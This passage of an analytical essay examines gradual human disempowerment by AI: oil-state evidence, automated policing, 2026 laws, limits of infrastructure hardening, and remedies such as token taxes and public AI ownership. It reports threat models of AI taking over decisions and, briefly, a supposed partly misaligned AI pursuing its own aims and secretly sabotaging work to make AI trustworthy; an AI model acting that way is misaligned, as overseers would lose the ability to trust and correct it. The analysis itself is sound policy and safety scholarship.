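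Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, and a badly governed country may depend on oil because it never built any other industry. So they followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. In general it did not, and in many of their tests greater reliance went with slightly more democracy.

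Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then governments nationalised the industry and kept the money themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder moves towards democracy after that change. Averaging over the longer period had hidden the effect.

Kulveit's comparison doesn't mention how this exchange applies to privately owned AI. If the danger comes from money that flows straight to the government, then a country where private companies own the AI resembles oil-producing countries before the 1970s. Its government would still depend on others for revenue, but on a handful of companies instead of millions of workers. Citizens would lose leverage whether the government or companies owned the AI. With private ownership, the government would probably need the companies' consent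 to rule. That arrangement might be easier for voters to resist than a self-sufficient dictatorship.

The evidence is also mainly about how dictatorships survive rather than how democracies end. Norway had been a democracy for generations when it began producing oil in 1971, and Norwegians still vote their governments out. An established democracy might be just as stable on AI revenue. However, every oil state, including Norway, still needs its own citizens to teach, nurse, police and fight, even if some hire foreigners to do part of this work. No state has ever been able to do without people in all these roles, so the oil data might understate the problem, and we can't use it to estimate by how much.

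On balance, the research offers decent evidence that a dictatorship with its own income is harder to democratise, but much weaker evidence that a democracy would stop being one because its taxes came from machines.

### Rivals, soldiers and police

A government that wants to act may still believe that acting would be too dangerous. If a swarm of drones is sixty seconds away and an officer needs twenty seconds to approve each interception, the defenders can stop three drones. An automated system that needs one second for each can stop sixty. A country whose neighbour has the automated system won't keep requiring the officer's approval for long, even if nine in ten voters want it to. People could still decide when to turn the system on, so the country would not have handed over all control of the war. But the same argument applies to every later step towards automation.

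Economic competition works in a similar way, but over years instead of seconds. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries which limit AI to protect their citizens' influence will fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the states where people have the least say. In the past, rivalry between states often helped ordinary people, because states that needed large armies and skilled workers had good reasons to build schools and extend the vote. If machines fight and work better than people do, competition no longer gives states those reasons.

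Leaders can choose, to some extent, how much weight to give international competition. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. In the October poll, fewer than half of Americans called competing with China highly important, while about eight in ten said the same of human control. Governments have agreed on limits with their enemies before, including on nuclear weapons, but inspectors would find it much harder to check how many decisions a foreign ministry has left to software than to count missiles. Jedlička expects countries to take different approaches, which is plausible for the next decade or two, but if some approaches make countries much stronger, the others may not last.

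The final check on a government within its own country is that people have to carry out its orders. In August 1991, when hardline officials tried to seize power in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Governments also avoid cruelty towards the groups their soldiers come from, since those soldiers might change sides. An automated unit would refuse an order only if somebody had designed it to, and the people giving the order might control the design.

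Surveillance used to need many people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, roughly one for every 180 people, and even more informers. Software that reads messages and recognises faces could watch more people with a small fraction of the staff. A government could then stop a protest before it formed, and Kulveit and colleagues think people would no longer have revolution as a last resort.

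Police forces and armies still consist mostly of people, and robotics lags behind software. While that is so, a determined population can probably force a government to change course even after losing much of its economic leverage. How quickly states automate their police and armies may therefore be a better guide to the third condition than any employment figure, but it is among the indicators for which no regular figures exist.

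### What governments did in 2026

If governments can see gradual displacement and want to stop it, their recent laws should show some sign of that. The table sorts the year's main measures by whether they respond to gradual change or to a discrete incident or abuse.

| Measure | What it does | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| California's ban on dismissals decided by AI alone | Keeps a person in the decision | Drift, but only at the moment of dismissal |
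| China's rules on human-like AI services | Restrict chatbots that imitate people | Drift in personal relationships |
| EU delay of high-risk duties | Postpones rules on sensitive uses of AI | Weakens an existing response to drift |
| EU bans on AI-generated intimate and child abuse images | Prohibit specific uses | Discrete abuse |
| White House accord | Asks companies for internal controls and outside audits | Incidents and dangerous systems |
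| Local votes on data centres | Block or limit construction | Visible projects, with some wider unease |

California's ban is the measure most directly concerned with the workplace. It stops an employer from letting a system dismiss somebody with no person involved. But a manager may still dismiss the whole claims department after seeing that the AI settles claims more cheaply, and those workers would lose their leverage even though a person made the decision.

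A draft of China's rules on human-like chatbots, published in December 2025, would have made companies warn people against excessive use and intervene when users showed signs of addiction. The rules took effect on 15 July. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba prepared beforehand to disable custom human-like agents. The rules bind companies, and no single disaster prompted them, so they are the clearest evidence in the list against the claim that governments can't see slow harms. They also give a government that citizens can't vote out more control over what people may talk to and what they may talk about.

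The EU's AI Act requires human oversight, among other duties, for high-risk uses of AI, including in hiring, dismissal and access to public benefits. It is one of the few laws anywhere that deal directly with delegating decisions to AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The same amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2026. Lawmakers acted quickly against a shocking abuse but delayed the rules on who makes decisions. They had a reasonable motive for the delay, which was to give companies more time to prepare, but Sahoo would have predicted this outcome.

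President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but these commitments can't be enforced in court. They also cover only systems that might do something dangerous, so a company could comply fully while replacing its entire staff with AI.

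None of these measures limits how many people companies may replace or compensates those people for the influence they lose. In October, New York had a commission examining AI's effects on its workforce, according to WXXI News. In the discussion Mills reports, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, complained that the government was doing far too little to prepare for changes in employment.

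Governments answered the year's most alarming incidents with a voluntary agreement, while China passed a binding law on one of the slow problems, so governments don't respond only to incidents. The measures that do address drift all protect an individual dealing with a machine, such as an employee who is about to lose her job or a lonely user talking to a chatbot, whom a lawmaker can picture. Nobody has passed a law to protect the influence workers or citizens have when they can withhold their work or taxes together, and it is hard to see who would draft one while that influence remains unmeasured.

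Another, more ordinary explanation is that AI has not yet put very large numbers of people out of work, and governments rarely pass laws against unemployment that hasn't happened. A short-sighted government and a patient one would have produced much the same list in 2026. If the job market for young people keeps getting worse while the national unemployment rate stays low, a patient government would begin to act, but a short-sighted one would wait for the national rate to rise. It would spend the new Congress's first months issuing subpoenas to technology executives, as Senator Ed Markey promised.

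## Does this route really bypass infrastructure and weapons?

Suppose governments wait too long, and people keep losing influence over their employers, their culture and their states. We can check whether this disproves the sufficiency claim by applying the earlier test, which assumes that every endpoint stays perfectly secure. The table traces the imaginary insurer and the country around it through the whole process.

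| Stage | What happens | Does anyone attack an endpoint? | Would hardening have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early delegation | The insurer lets an AI system settle its claims | No | No |
| Lost leverage | Strikes and boycotts stop hurting companies, and the state stops needing taxes on wages | No | No |
| Relative disempowerment | People live well on dividends and state payments but decide very little | No | No |
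| No way back | Software replaces most police and soldiers | No, the government buys it openly | Only if the rules on weapons also require people to operate them |
| Absolute disempowerment through prices | Companies outbid people for land, energy and food | No, though police may enforce evictions | No |
| Absolute disempowerment through violence | A government or faction turns weapons on the population | Yes | Perhaps |

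In the first three rows, everything happens through purchases, contracts and elections, so there is nothing for hardening to block. Even in the fifth row, the grid works perfectly, but it delivers most of its electricity to companies that can outbid households.

A society could stop at any row, and the evidence so far covers only the first and part of the second. Critics who doubt that the route avoids endpoints are mostly thinking of the last three rows. Others doubt that the third row is bad enough to count.

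### A loss with no disaster

Sienicki and Sienicki treat this kind of loss separately from more familiar disasters. They use failure-mode analysis, which means breaking a feared outcome into steps and asking what could stop each one. An AI disaster typically has many steps: a hazard does real damage, the damage spreads, people fail to contain it, and the survivors fail to recover. The delegation pathway is shorter and doesn't require anything to break down. AI systems take over important decisions, people gradually lose meaningful influence, and then the realistic ways of restoring it disappear.

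Their notation keeps the two routes apart:

- *E* is the event that humanity goes extinct, suffers an irreversible collapse or permanently loses its influence.
- *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and *C*ᶜ means that no such catastrophe happens.
- *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids all three outcomes in *E* if *C* does happen.

The total risk is then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* ∩ *C*ᶜ)

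The first part is the chance of a catastrophe that ends in one of the three outcomes. The symbol ∩ means "and", so the second part is the chance of reaching one of them without any catastrophe.

Suppose, with invented figures, that P(*C*) is 10 per cent and *Q* is 80 per cent, so the first part is 2 per cent. Suppose also that the second part is 1 per cent, so the total risk is 3 per cent. If hardening halves the chance of catastrophe and better recovery plans raise *Q* to 90 per cent, the first part falls to 0.5 per cent. The second part is still 1 per cent, which is now two thirds of the remaining risk.

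Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these numbers, but they insist that nobody may leave out the second part without explicitly assuming that it is zero. Anyone who thought hardening was sufficient would have to assume something very close to that. The second part doesn't exactly match the losses that hardening can't prevent, though. If a faction quietly took over an arsenal and ruled by threat, the loss might fall in the second part even though better locks could have prevented it.

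They also distinguish how much influence people have from whether they can keep it or get it back. *H* is people's effective influence at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong, and *Q* is the chance of keeping or restoring it. Two countries could both have an *H* of 0.3. In one, people still staff the army and could vote to take decisions back from AI systems. In the other, machines do the policing and nobody remembers how the ministries work. The countries might look alike in a survey, but the second has a much lower *Q*.

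Neither number has an agreed scale, and a low *Q* would not prove that the loss was permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't show that recovery is impossible. Permanence is the hardest part of the delegation pathway to support, because even a century of powerlessness would not rule out a later recovery.

### A slow decline that ends in a blackout

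A slow process can still depend on a final event to cause catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which a very powerful AI causes abruptly, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example, set in 2040, is called the "perfect storm MISTER" after its components: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Up to this point, the story resembles gradual disempowerment.

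Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people riot. After years of fabricated news, they don't trust one another or their governments, so nobody can organise a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Hardening would help at several points in this story. A secure grid would stop the attack that sets off the collapse. Secure household devices would deny attackers the networks of hijacked machines they use earlier. DNA screening would hinder the small laboratories that use AI to design pathogens.

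But Kasirzadeh thinks that once a society is fragile enough, even a modest disturbance could bring it down. Suppose ten events could each trigger the collapse, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of happening in any year. The chance of at least one is about 40 per cent a year. If hardening rules out six of them, the chance falls to about 19 per cent, and the average wait for a trigger rises from two and a half years to more than five. The extra time is valuable, but only if someone uses it to repair the society.

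The catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes happens because institutions stop working. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions may work better than ever while serving something other than people. Stronger infrastructure protects against the first problem but could make a society with the second even more stable.

### Who carries out the evictions?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose land, energy and food simply because others pay more for them. But somebody would still have to evict families who can't pay the rent but won't leave, and guard food from hungry people who would take it. The route in the fifth row therefore depends on at least the threat of force, and a critic could reasonably say that it doesn't avoid weapons.

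The Highland Clearances are a precedent for the kind of force this route would need. From about 1750 to 1860, Scottish landowners evicted tens of thousands of tenants, largely because sheep farmers would pay more for the land. Sheriff's officers carried out many of the evictions, sometimes backed by soldiers. They acted under the law and with the state's own weapons, so better locks on the armouries would not have prevented the evictions.

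The tenants could at least move to the coast, to Glasgow or to Canada, where other people wanted their labour. If AI did most of the work everywhere, people who lost their homes would have no comparable place to go.

Hardening keeps weapons and essential systems away from people who have no right to use them. It does not restrain an owner or a government acting within the law, and it would make farms and power stations harder for evicted people to occupy. So the final stage of displacement may require force, but not necessarily a kind that hardening prevents.

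A defender of hardening could answer by widening the idea of misuse to include what governments do with their own weapons. For example, the law might require a human officer to approve any use of force against citizens. That could make a real difference in the fourth row, but it would be a rule about how to divide power within the state, whereas hardening usually means protections like fences and firewalls.

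Such a rule could also weaken without anyone breaking it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control within military systems may shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before people have given up their authority. An officer who approves every strike the software recommends has lost most of her say even though she still holds the same job, and an inspector who checked only the locks and passwords would find nothing wrong. According to the position paper, researchers still lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment even for military AI, so the paper can't show how far this loss of control has gone, only that it is possible.

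### A war along the way

People might fight before they are evicted. Jedlička expects them to organise and fight, and offers the printing press as a precedent. It let the ideas of the Reformation spread widely, and he thinks it plausibly contributed to later European conflicts, including the Thirty Years' War. That war killed millions of people, although the printers who helped spread the arguments behind it had not attacked anybody. He doesn't claim that AI will repeat this, only that it could.

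AI could lead to war in a similarly indirect way. Unemployed people might sabotage data centres and power lines, a frightened government might send armed drones against the saboteurs, and a faction might try to seize an arsenal. If one of these events caused the final catastrophe, the route would have passed through an endpoint, and good defences might have interrupted it.

This reduces the number of cases that count against the sufficiency claim but probably doesn't eliminate them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drift has a 5 per cent chance of going far enough to matter, and that war decides the outcome in four out of five such cases. That leaves a 1 per cent risk of the drift mattering without passing through any endpoint. The counterexample would be merely theoretical only if displacement almost always led to war.

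Rulers have lost power both with and without violence. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud said that kings once owned everything and held absolute power, but ended up as figureheads with little freedom to act. In England, some of that decline was violent. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was executed in 1649, and William of Orange landed with another army in 1688. But later monarchs lost most of their remaining power without a battle, and none has refused to approve a bill since 1708.

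Hardening might also affect who wins a conflict over displacement. Most of the English workers who broke looms and threshing machines had no vote, so sabotage was one of the few ways they could put pressure on their employers. Secure infrastructure would take that option away from desperate people as well as from terrorists, so it could prevent a war but leave the people who would have fought it powerless.

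### If a few people stay in charge

The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose their influence, but doubts that everyone would. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. As in Greenblatt's objection, loyal AI systems could warn them before they lost control, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. In the worst case, the post suggests, they could stay in a bunker while their AI delegates compete for them, and come out later to claim what the delegates have won.

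The post also gives two reasons why people might stay rich even if AI systems earned wages. Companies could copy the systems so easily that competition might push those wages down to the cost of running them. A government could also tax more than half of the systems' earnings and give the money to people.

The post includes a guess that a scenario in which well-behaved AI leaves every human powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is one person's impression, from very rough notes based on a couple of days' work, but nobody has a better estimate. Anyone who thinks all humans would lose power should be able to explain how a president with an honest, superhuman AI adviser would lose it.

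Duvenaud's kings don't supply that explanation, because they lost their power to other people, as the English aristocrats did.

The post is more sympathetic to a case in which AI is somewhat misaligned but not seeking power. About twenty leading AI companies compete, and their customers gain an advantage by letting AI systems pursue worthless aims of their own some of the time. People then adopt beliefs that justify this. They say they have no right to judge what an AI wants, or stop caring what happens in twenty years. Those who still want the truth use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. In this case, no human group stays in charge, even though AI doesn't have to attack anything.

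This scenario also faces an objection. It would take years, and in that time companies would presumably put millions of AI systems to work on making AI more reliable. The post suggests that such partial misalignment might therefore not last. The systems might be trustworthy enough to make AI steadily more trustworthy, or so untrustworthy that they made little progress, perhaps because they were seeking power and secretly sabotaging the work.

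If the critics are right that a small group ends up ruling, the sufficiency claim depends on how that group gained power. A coup would have involved weapons, so hardening might have stopped it. But the post also describes a route where a rich and powerful minority lets markets, competition and culture take their course, and everyone else loses influence without anybody seizing it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes similar mechanisms. Companies with the most data and computing power can use them to gain more, and states can use surveillance and automated administration to reduce officials' discretion, all without stealing weapons or switching off a grid.

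Rule by a few people is a different catastrophe from rule by no one. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to somebody, so the same event can leave one group in control and another without it. Whether "humanity" has lost its influence when 300 people have kept theirs is partly a matter of definition, and Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how *H* should treat influence so unevenly shared. The answer affects how people should respond, because restraining a president is a different task from restraining a machine. It matters much less to the sufficiency claim, which covers every kind of catastrophe.

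The difficulty is again permanence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes a warning that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, their allies quarrelled or their soldiers refused to fire. Automated forces might remove the risk of soldiers refusing to fire, but 300 rulers would still have many reasons to quarrel.

### Comfortable and powerless

People in the third row might be healthier, richer and freer from drudgery than anyone alive today. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if AI systems really shared human interests, handing decisions to them could be one of the best choices people ever made. Because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, the post compares leaving the big decisions to them with leaving them to a ten-year-old.

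Losing control can also be good. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who points out that controlling yourself is usually good, while controlling other people, as a slave owner does, is not. They add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. For example, someone could let an AI system handle the details of running every government department but keep the most important decision, which is whether to replace the system or change its aims.

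The danger begins when people can no longer withdraw. A woman who asks a trustee to manage all her money has lost very little as long as she can dismiss the trustee. If she can't, she may be just as comfortable today, but her future depends on the trustee staying honest for the rest of her life.

For a whole civilisation, that could be a very long time. If the arrangement had a 2 per cent chance of starting to harm people in any decade, the chance of this happening at least once in 500 years would be about 64 per cent. People might repair the damage each time, but only if they could still change the system.

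Zvi thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long once AI systems controlled the future and a growing share of its real resources. If he is right, the third row is dangerous because it leads to the fifth. But his forecast is about a later stage, and it doesn't make comfort itself a catastrophe.

Someone who judges a society only by how well people live can therefore reject the counterexample until living standards fall. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that counting a prosperous but powerless future as existential involves a moral judgement about which kinds of influence matter. A comfortable arrangement doesn't count as existential while people can still reverse it, but there is a strong case that it does once they have permanently lost that ability.

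### When AI runs the defences

Infrastructure hardening could itself encourage the drift. Attackers who use AI can work faster than a human security team can respond, so defenders have good reason to automate too. The work they hand over to AI includes some of the jobs that give people the most leverage, such as running power stations.

Google made the same move from advice to action as the imaginary insurer, on a smaller scale, when it automated cooling in its data centres. In 2016 a system from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, was recommending how to cool the buildings, and staff checked and carried out its recommendations. By 2018 the system was adjusting the cooling itself, partly because staff found that acting on its advice took too much effort. It cut the energy used for cooling by about 30 per cent on average. Google limited what the system could do and let operators take over at any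 time, so the change was sensible and reversible.

Defenders are automating security work as well. In the 2025 final of a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems working without human help found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. Anthropic uses an automated monitor to block some of its agents' actions before they happen. These examples show that AI can do useful defensive work, but these systems have far less responsibility than one in charge of a national grid would have.

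Automated defence can create its own weaknesses. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a failure that spreads from one system to the next from a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a flaw. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The computers failed without any attack because they all ran the same security software, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

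Staff who can operate equipment by hand are also a defence against attackers. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The utilities restored it within hours by sending crews to operate the substations manually. A utility that had dismissed those crews to pay for better software might have suffered fewer attacks, but it would have taken much longer to recover from this one.

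Hardening therefore doesn't have to increase dependence on AI. Spare transformers, separate control networks and trained crews make a grid safer without transferring any decisions to software. The risk comes from one way of hardening, in which an AI system detects an attack, chooses the response and runs the plant afterwards, while the people who used to do this work lose their jobs or their skills.

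### Sufficient or useful?

The claim that hardening is sufficient fails because most people could permanently lose their influence even if every endpoint were perfectly secure, whether or not a small group stayed in charge. Nobody has shown that this is likely, and the claim that the loss would be permanent rests more on argument than evidence. But hardening can be sufficient only if this risk is close to zero, which nobody has shown either.

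A defender of hardening can reply that voters and governments will correct the drift in time, or that losing influence is no catastrophe if people remain comfortable. Both replies are serious, but neither depends on how well grids or weapons are guarded, so anyone who relies on them has already accepted that hardening is not enough by itself.

The claim that hardening is useful still holds. If defences cut the risk that passes through endpoints from 8 per cent to 2, as in the earlier invented example, they would have to raise the other risk by more than six percentage points to do harm overall. There is no evidence of an effect anywhere near that size. Hardening might even reduce the other risk, because a catastrophe could speed up disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki note. After a long blackout, a government might give an AI system emergency control of the economy and never take it back.

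How much hardening helps depends partly on whether people or AI do the work. A utility that trains crews to run the grid by hand protects its customers and keeps workers whom the government can't ignore, because a strike could cut off power. A utility that leaves everything to an AI system may protect its customers just as well for years, but its workers would lose that leverage.

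## What would protect against this route?

A utility has good reason to pay for locks on its control room, and it doesn't need intruders to cooperate. Preventing gradual disempowerment would require restraint from the people who gain by continuing. The insurer saves money on claims, its customers get paid in a day, and the government needs both to keep growing. Some of those who gain will also pay to avoid restraint. Common Dreams' *'As Toxic as AIPAC'* reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry, began 2026 with $70 million.

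Kulveit and colleagues suggest many remedies but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because each limit means giving up something valuable, and the more companies and countries have to give up, the harder they will try to get around it. They think a lasting solution needs research into how to keep whole societies, not just individual AI systems, serving people.

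| Proposal | Human influence it would protect | How far anyone has got |
|---|---|---|
| Required human decisions | Explicit control, and some workers' power to refuse | European law since 2018 |
| Limits on AI ownership | Owners' control of capital | AI systems have no property rights today |
| Taxes on AI use | State revenue, and people's spending if the state shares it | Bills in the US Congress |
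| Public ownership | Income from capital, and perhaps shareholder votes | Oil funds in Norway and Alaska |
| AI delegates | Bargaining and political voice | Experiments |
| Cultural safeguards | People's ability to form and share their own views | A trial of incomes for artists in Ireland |

### Requiring a person to decide

A law can reserve certain decisions for people, such as dismissing an employee, sentencing a prisoner or using force on a crowd. Whether this preserves any human influence depends on the conditions those people work under. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four things an overseer needs: the power to step in, enough knowledge to see a problem, control over her own work (which means not being exhausted, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly. A claims reviewer with 22 seconds for each case has the power to step in but can't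 learn enough about the case to use it.

Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machines. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023, five years after the law took effect, the EU's highest court closed this one way around it by ruling that the scoring itself counts as an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it.

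Such laws can also do harm. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) cites the researcher Ben Green, who concluded in 2022 that people can't do the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty systems look legitimate. He would rather have institutions oversee the algorithms than rely on individual reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "Oversight degrades the overseer", because watching a machine erodes the skills needed to correct it. It recommends saving people's attention for the decisions that need it, making them think each case through as they decide it, and measuring how well their oversight works.

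A stricter law could set a minimum time per claim. If the imaginary insurer had to spend ten minutes on each of its 1,600 weekly claims, it would need about 267 hours a week, or nearly seven full-time handlers. At $50 an hour, that adds a little over $8 to the cost of each claim. Customers would pay for it, but the handlers would regain some leverage because the insurer couldn't legally settle claims without them.

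Human decisions can't be required everywhere. According to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), EU guidelines accept that human intervention in every decision may be neither possible nor desirable. Foreign competition also rules out the requirement in some sectors. A country can impose it on every insurer that sells policies there, even foreign ones, but not on an enemy's drones or a rival's steelworks. The requirement is therefore most likely to last in courts, benefit offices and police forces, which have no foreign competitors. Of these, police forces matter most because officers can refuse orders.

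### Limits on what AI can own

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets and their participation in markets. This would disrupt little at present, because AI systems can't legally own anything. It would protect human owners from the gradual loss of wealth to AI agents that Millidge describes.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes almost the opposite, letting AI systems run corporations. It considers the objection that these companies would hasten gradual disempowerment, and replies that it isn't clear AI systems with corporations would be worse than AI systems without them.

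A company could comply with a ban on AI ownership and still leave an AI in control, because its human owner could sign whatever the AI manager proposed. This resembles the worry that shareholders will no longer understand their own firms. The ban would work better if it also limited how much money an AI system could spend without a person's approval. Firms might then register in a country with looser rules, although a country with a large market could bar them from trading in it.

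### Taxing AI use

AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often only part of a word. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on these sales. They start from the fact that governments raise much of their money from work. They borrow a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can collect in taxes on labour, as a share of national income:

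(1 − *α*) ÷ [1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)]

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when governments tax it. If *ε* is 1, the limit is 37.5 per cent when capital receives 40 per cent of income, and about 9 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent.

Suppose someone in Greece buys a dollar's worth of tokens from an American company. Under a 10 per cent tax on the sale, the company owes the Greek government 10 cents. It can't avoid the tax by moving its data centres to a tax haven, and countries with no AI industry still get some revenue. Companies below a certain size pay nothing.

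The tax applies only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another is exempt. Economists often advise against taxing what businesses buy, because it distorts how they produce things. But the exemption seems to mean that someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe pays the tax, while an insurer that uses AI to settle claims does not. The tax would then raise money without giving the insurer any reason to keep its claims handlers. Falk and Tsoukalas studied a tax on each automated task, which would apply directly to the insurer's decision to automate.

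Companies could cheat by reporting too few tokens. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, and many models write hidden reasoning that nobody outside the company sees. Irwin and colleagues would make the firms that rent out computing power check the reports in three stages:

1. The computing firm compares the reported tokens with its own records.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, the company pays a standard amount based on typical use of that model. If the norm for an answer is 1,000 tokens and the company reports 400, it pays for 1,000. Norway uses a similar method to tax oil companies.
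3. If there is no reliable norm, outside auditors inspect how the model produced its answers.

Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to do the first two stages reliably, so at present only the most intrusive stage would work. Some AI companies own the computers their models run on, so they would be checking themselves. A business that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines would avoid the checks. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such businesses.

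They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation. If engineers halve the computation needed for an answer, a tax on computation halves too, although the answer replaces just as much human work. But the token tax they propose is a percentage of the price, so it also halves if competition makes providers pass the saving on to customers. A fixed charge per token would avoid this.

They also want governments to pass the tax before those governments lose their incentive to look after citizens, but to address worries about innovation, they suggest starting it only once AI has transformed the economy. A law passed now with a rate that rises later could satisfy both aims.

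A bill in the US House of Representatives works roughly like that. Big AI companies would pay a tax on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The rates would start at 2 per cent of token value or 3 per cent of revenue, and rise if unemployment went above 5 per cent (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The money would fund jobs in house building, infrastructure, and care for children and the elderly. A company that used a freely downloadable model to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself. That closes a gap in Irwin and colleagues' scheme if inspectors can find the model.

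Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax AI use, digital advertising revenue at 5 per cent, and excess profits at 50 per cent, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that the money would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 per cent of former wages for 26 weeks. It would also fund training for work that relies on human judgement and physical presence. The bill had no co-sponsors when Roll Call wrote about it.

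A country could probably keep a tax on AI sales even if others refused to adopt one, because domestic and foreign sellers would both pay it. The country would still have to withstand diplomatic pressure. When France introduced a 3 per cent tax on large technology companies' digital revenue in 2019, the United States threatened tariffs on French goods. France kept the tax, and Amazon passed the cost on to its sellers. A tax that also covered business use would be harder to keep, because the country's companies would pay more for AI than their competitors abroad.

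Even a successful token tax would preserve only some of people's influence. Irwin and colleagues cite rentier states as a warning, but a government funded by token taxes would resemble one. Casar's jobs programme partly avoids this problem, because striking care workers are harder to ignore than people who only receive a payment.

### Owning a share

Senator Bernie Sanders proposes taking shares from AI companies instead of cash. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* puts the fund at about $7 trillion and says a 5 per cent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. The government would also get voting shares and half the seats on each board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*.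 The plan would therefore protect some of the public's control as well as its income, but TAG24 gives it virtually no chance of passing.

A single transfer of shares doesn't make AI more expensive to run, so these companies could still match their foreign rivals' prices. But investors might fear a second transfer and put their money into companies abroad. The fund could also end up holding half of today's leaders and nothing in the companies that overtake them, which is how Millidge expects existing owners to lose their share.

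A public fund can pay everyone a dividend for decades, but the size of the dividend depends on what the government decides. Norway's oil fund is worth $2.3 trillion, and Alaska's has paid each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year for decades, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans were furious, and the next governor won office promising to restore the full amount, but the state has usually paid less than the old formula would have given.

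Government ownership might make that problem worse, since Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered democracy after governments took over the industry. Norway has avoided this. Its sovereign wealth fund never owns more than 10 per cent of any listed company, so it earns income without running businesses.

Giving shares directly to people would reduce their dependence on the state. In 1992, Russia gave nearly 150 million citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply because they needed cash, and a small number of buyers gained control of valuable companies. A ban on selling would prevent that, but millions of small shareholders would still struggle to direct a company run by AI.

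### AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates, which would argue and bargain for individual people quickly enough to keep up with other AI systems. This proposal probably survives competition better than any other, because people gain from using good delegates and nobody has to give up a competitive advantage.

Delegates could help people act together. In the earlier example, none of the insurer's million customers had a reason to pay an extra $20 alone for a policy whose $50 benefit was spread across all of them. With delegates, each customer could promise to buy the policy only if at least 900,000 customers did so in total. If exactly 900,000 joined, each of them would pay $20, and every customer would receive $45 worth of benefit.

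But the customers who stayed out would get the $45 for nothing, so a delegate that served its user perfectly might advise her to let others sign. Requiring all million customers to sign would remove that incentive, but it would also let one stubborn person block the policy. Faithful delegates make negotiation easier, but their users' interests can still conflict.

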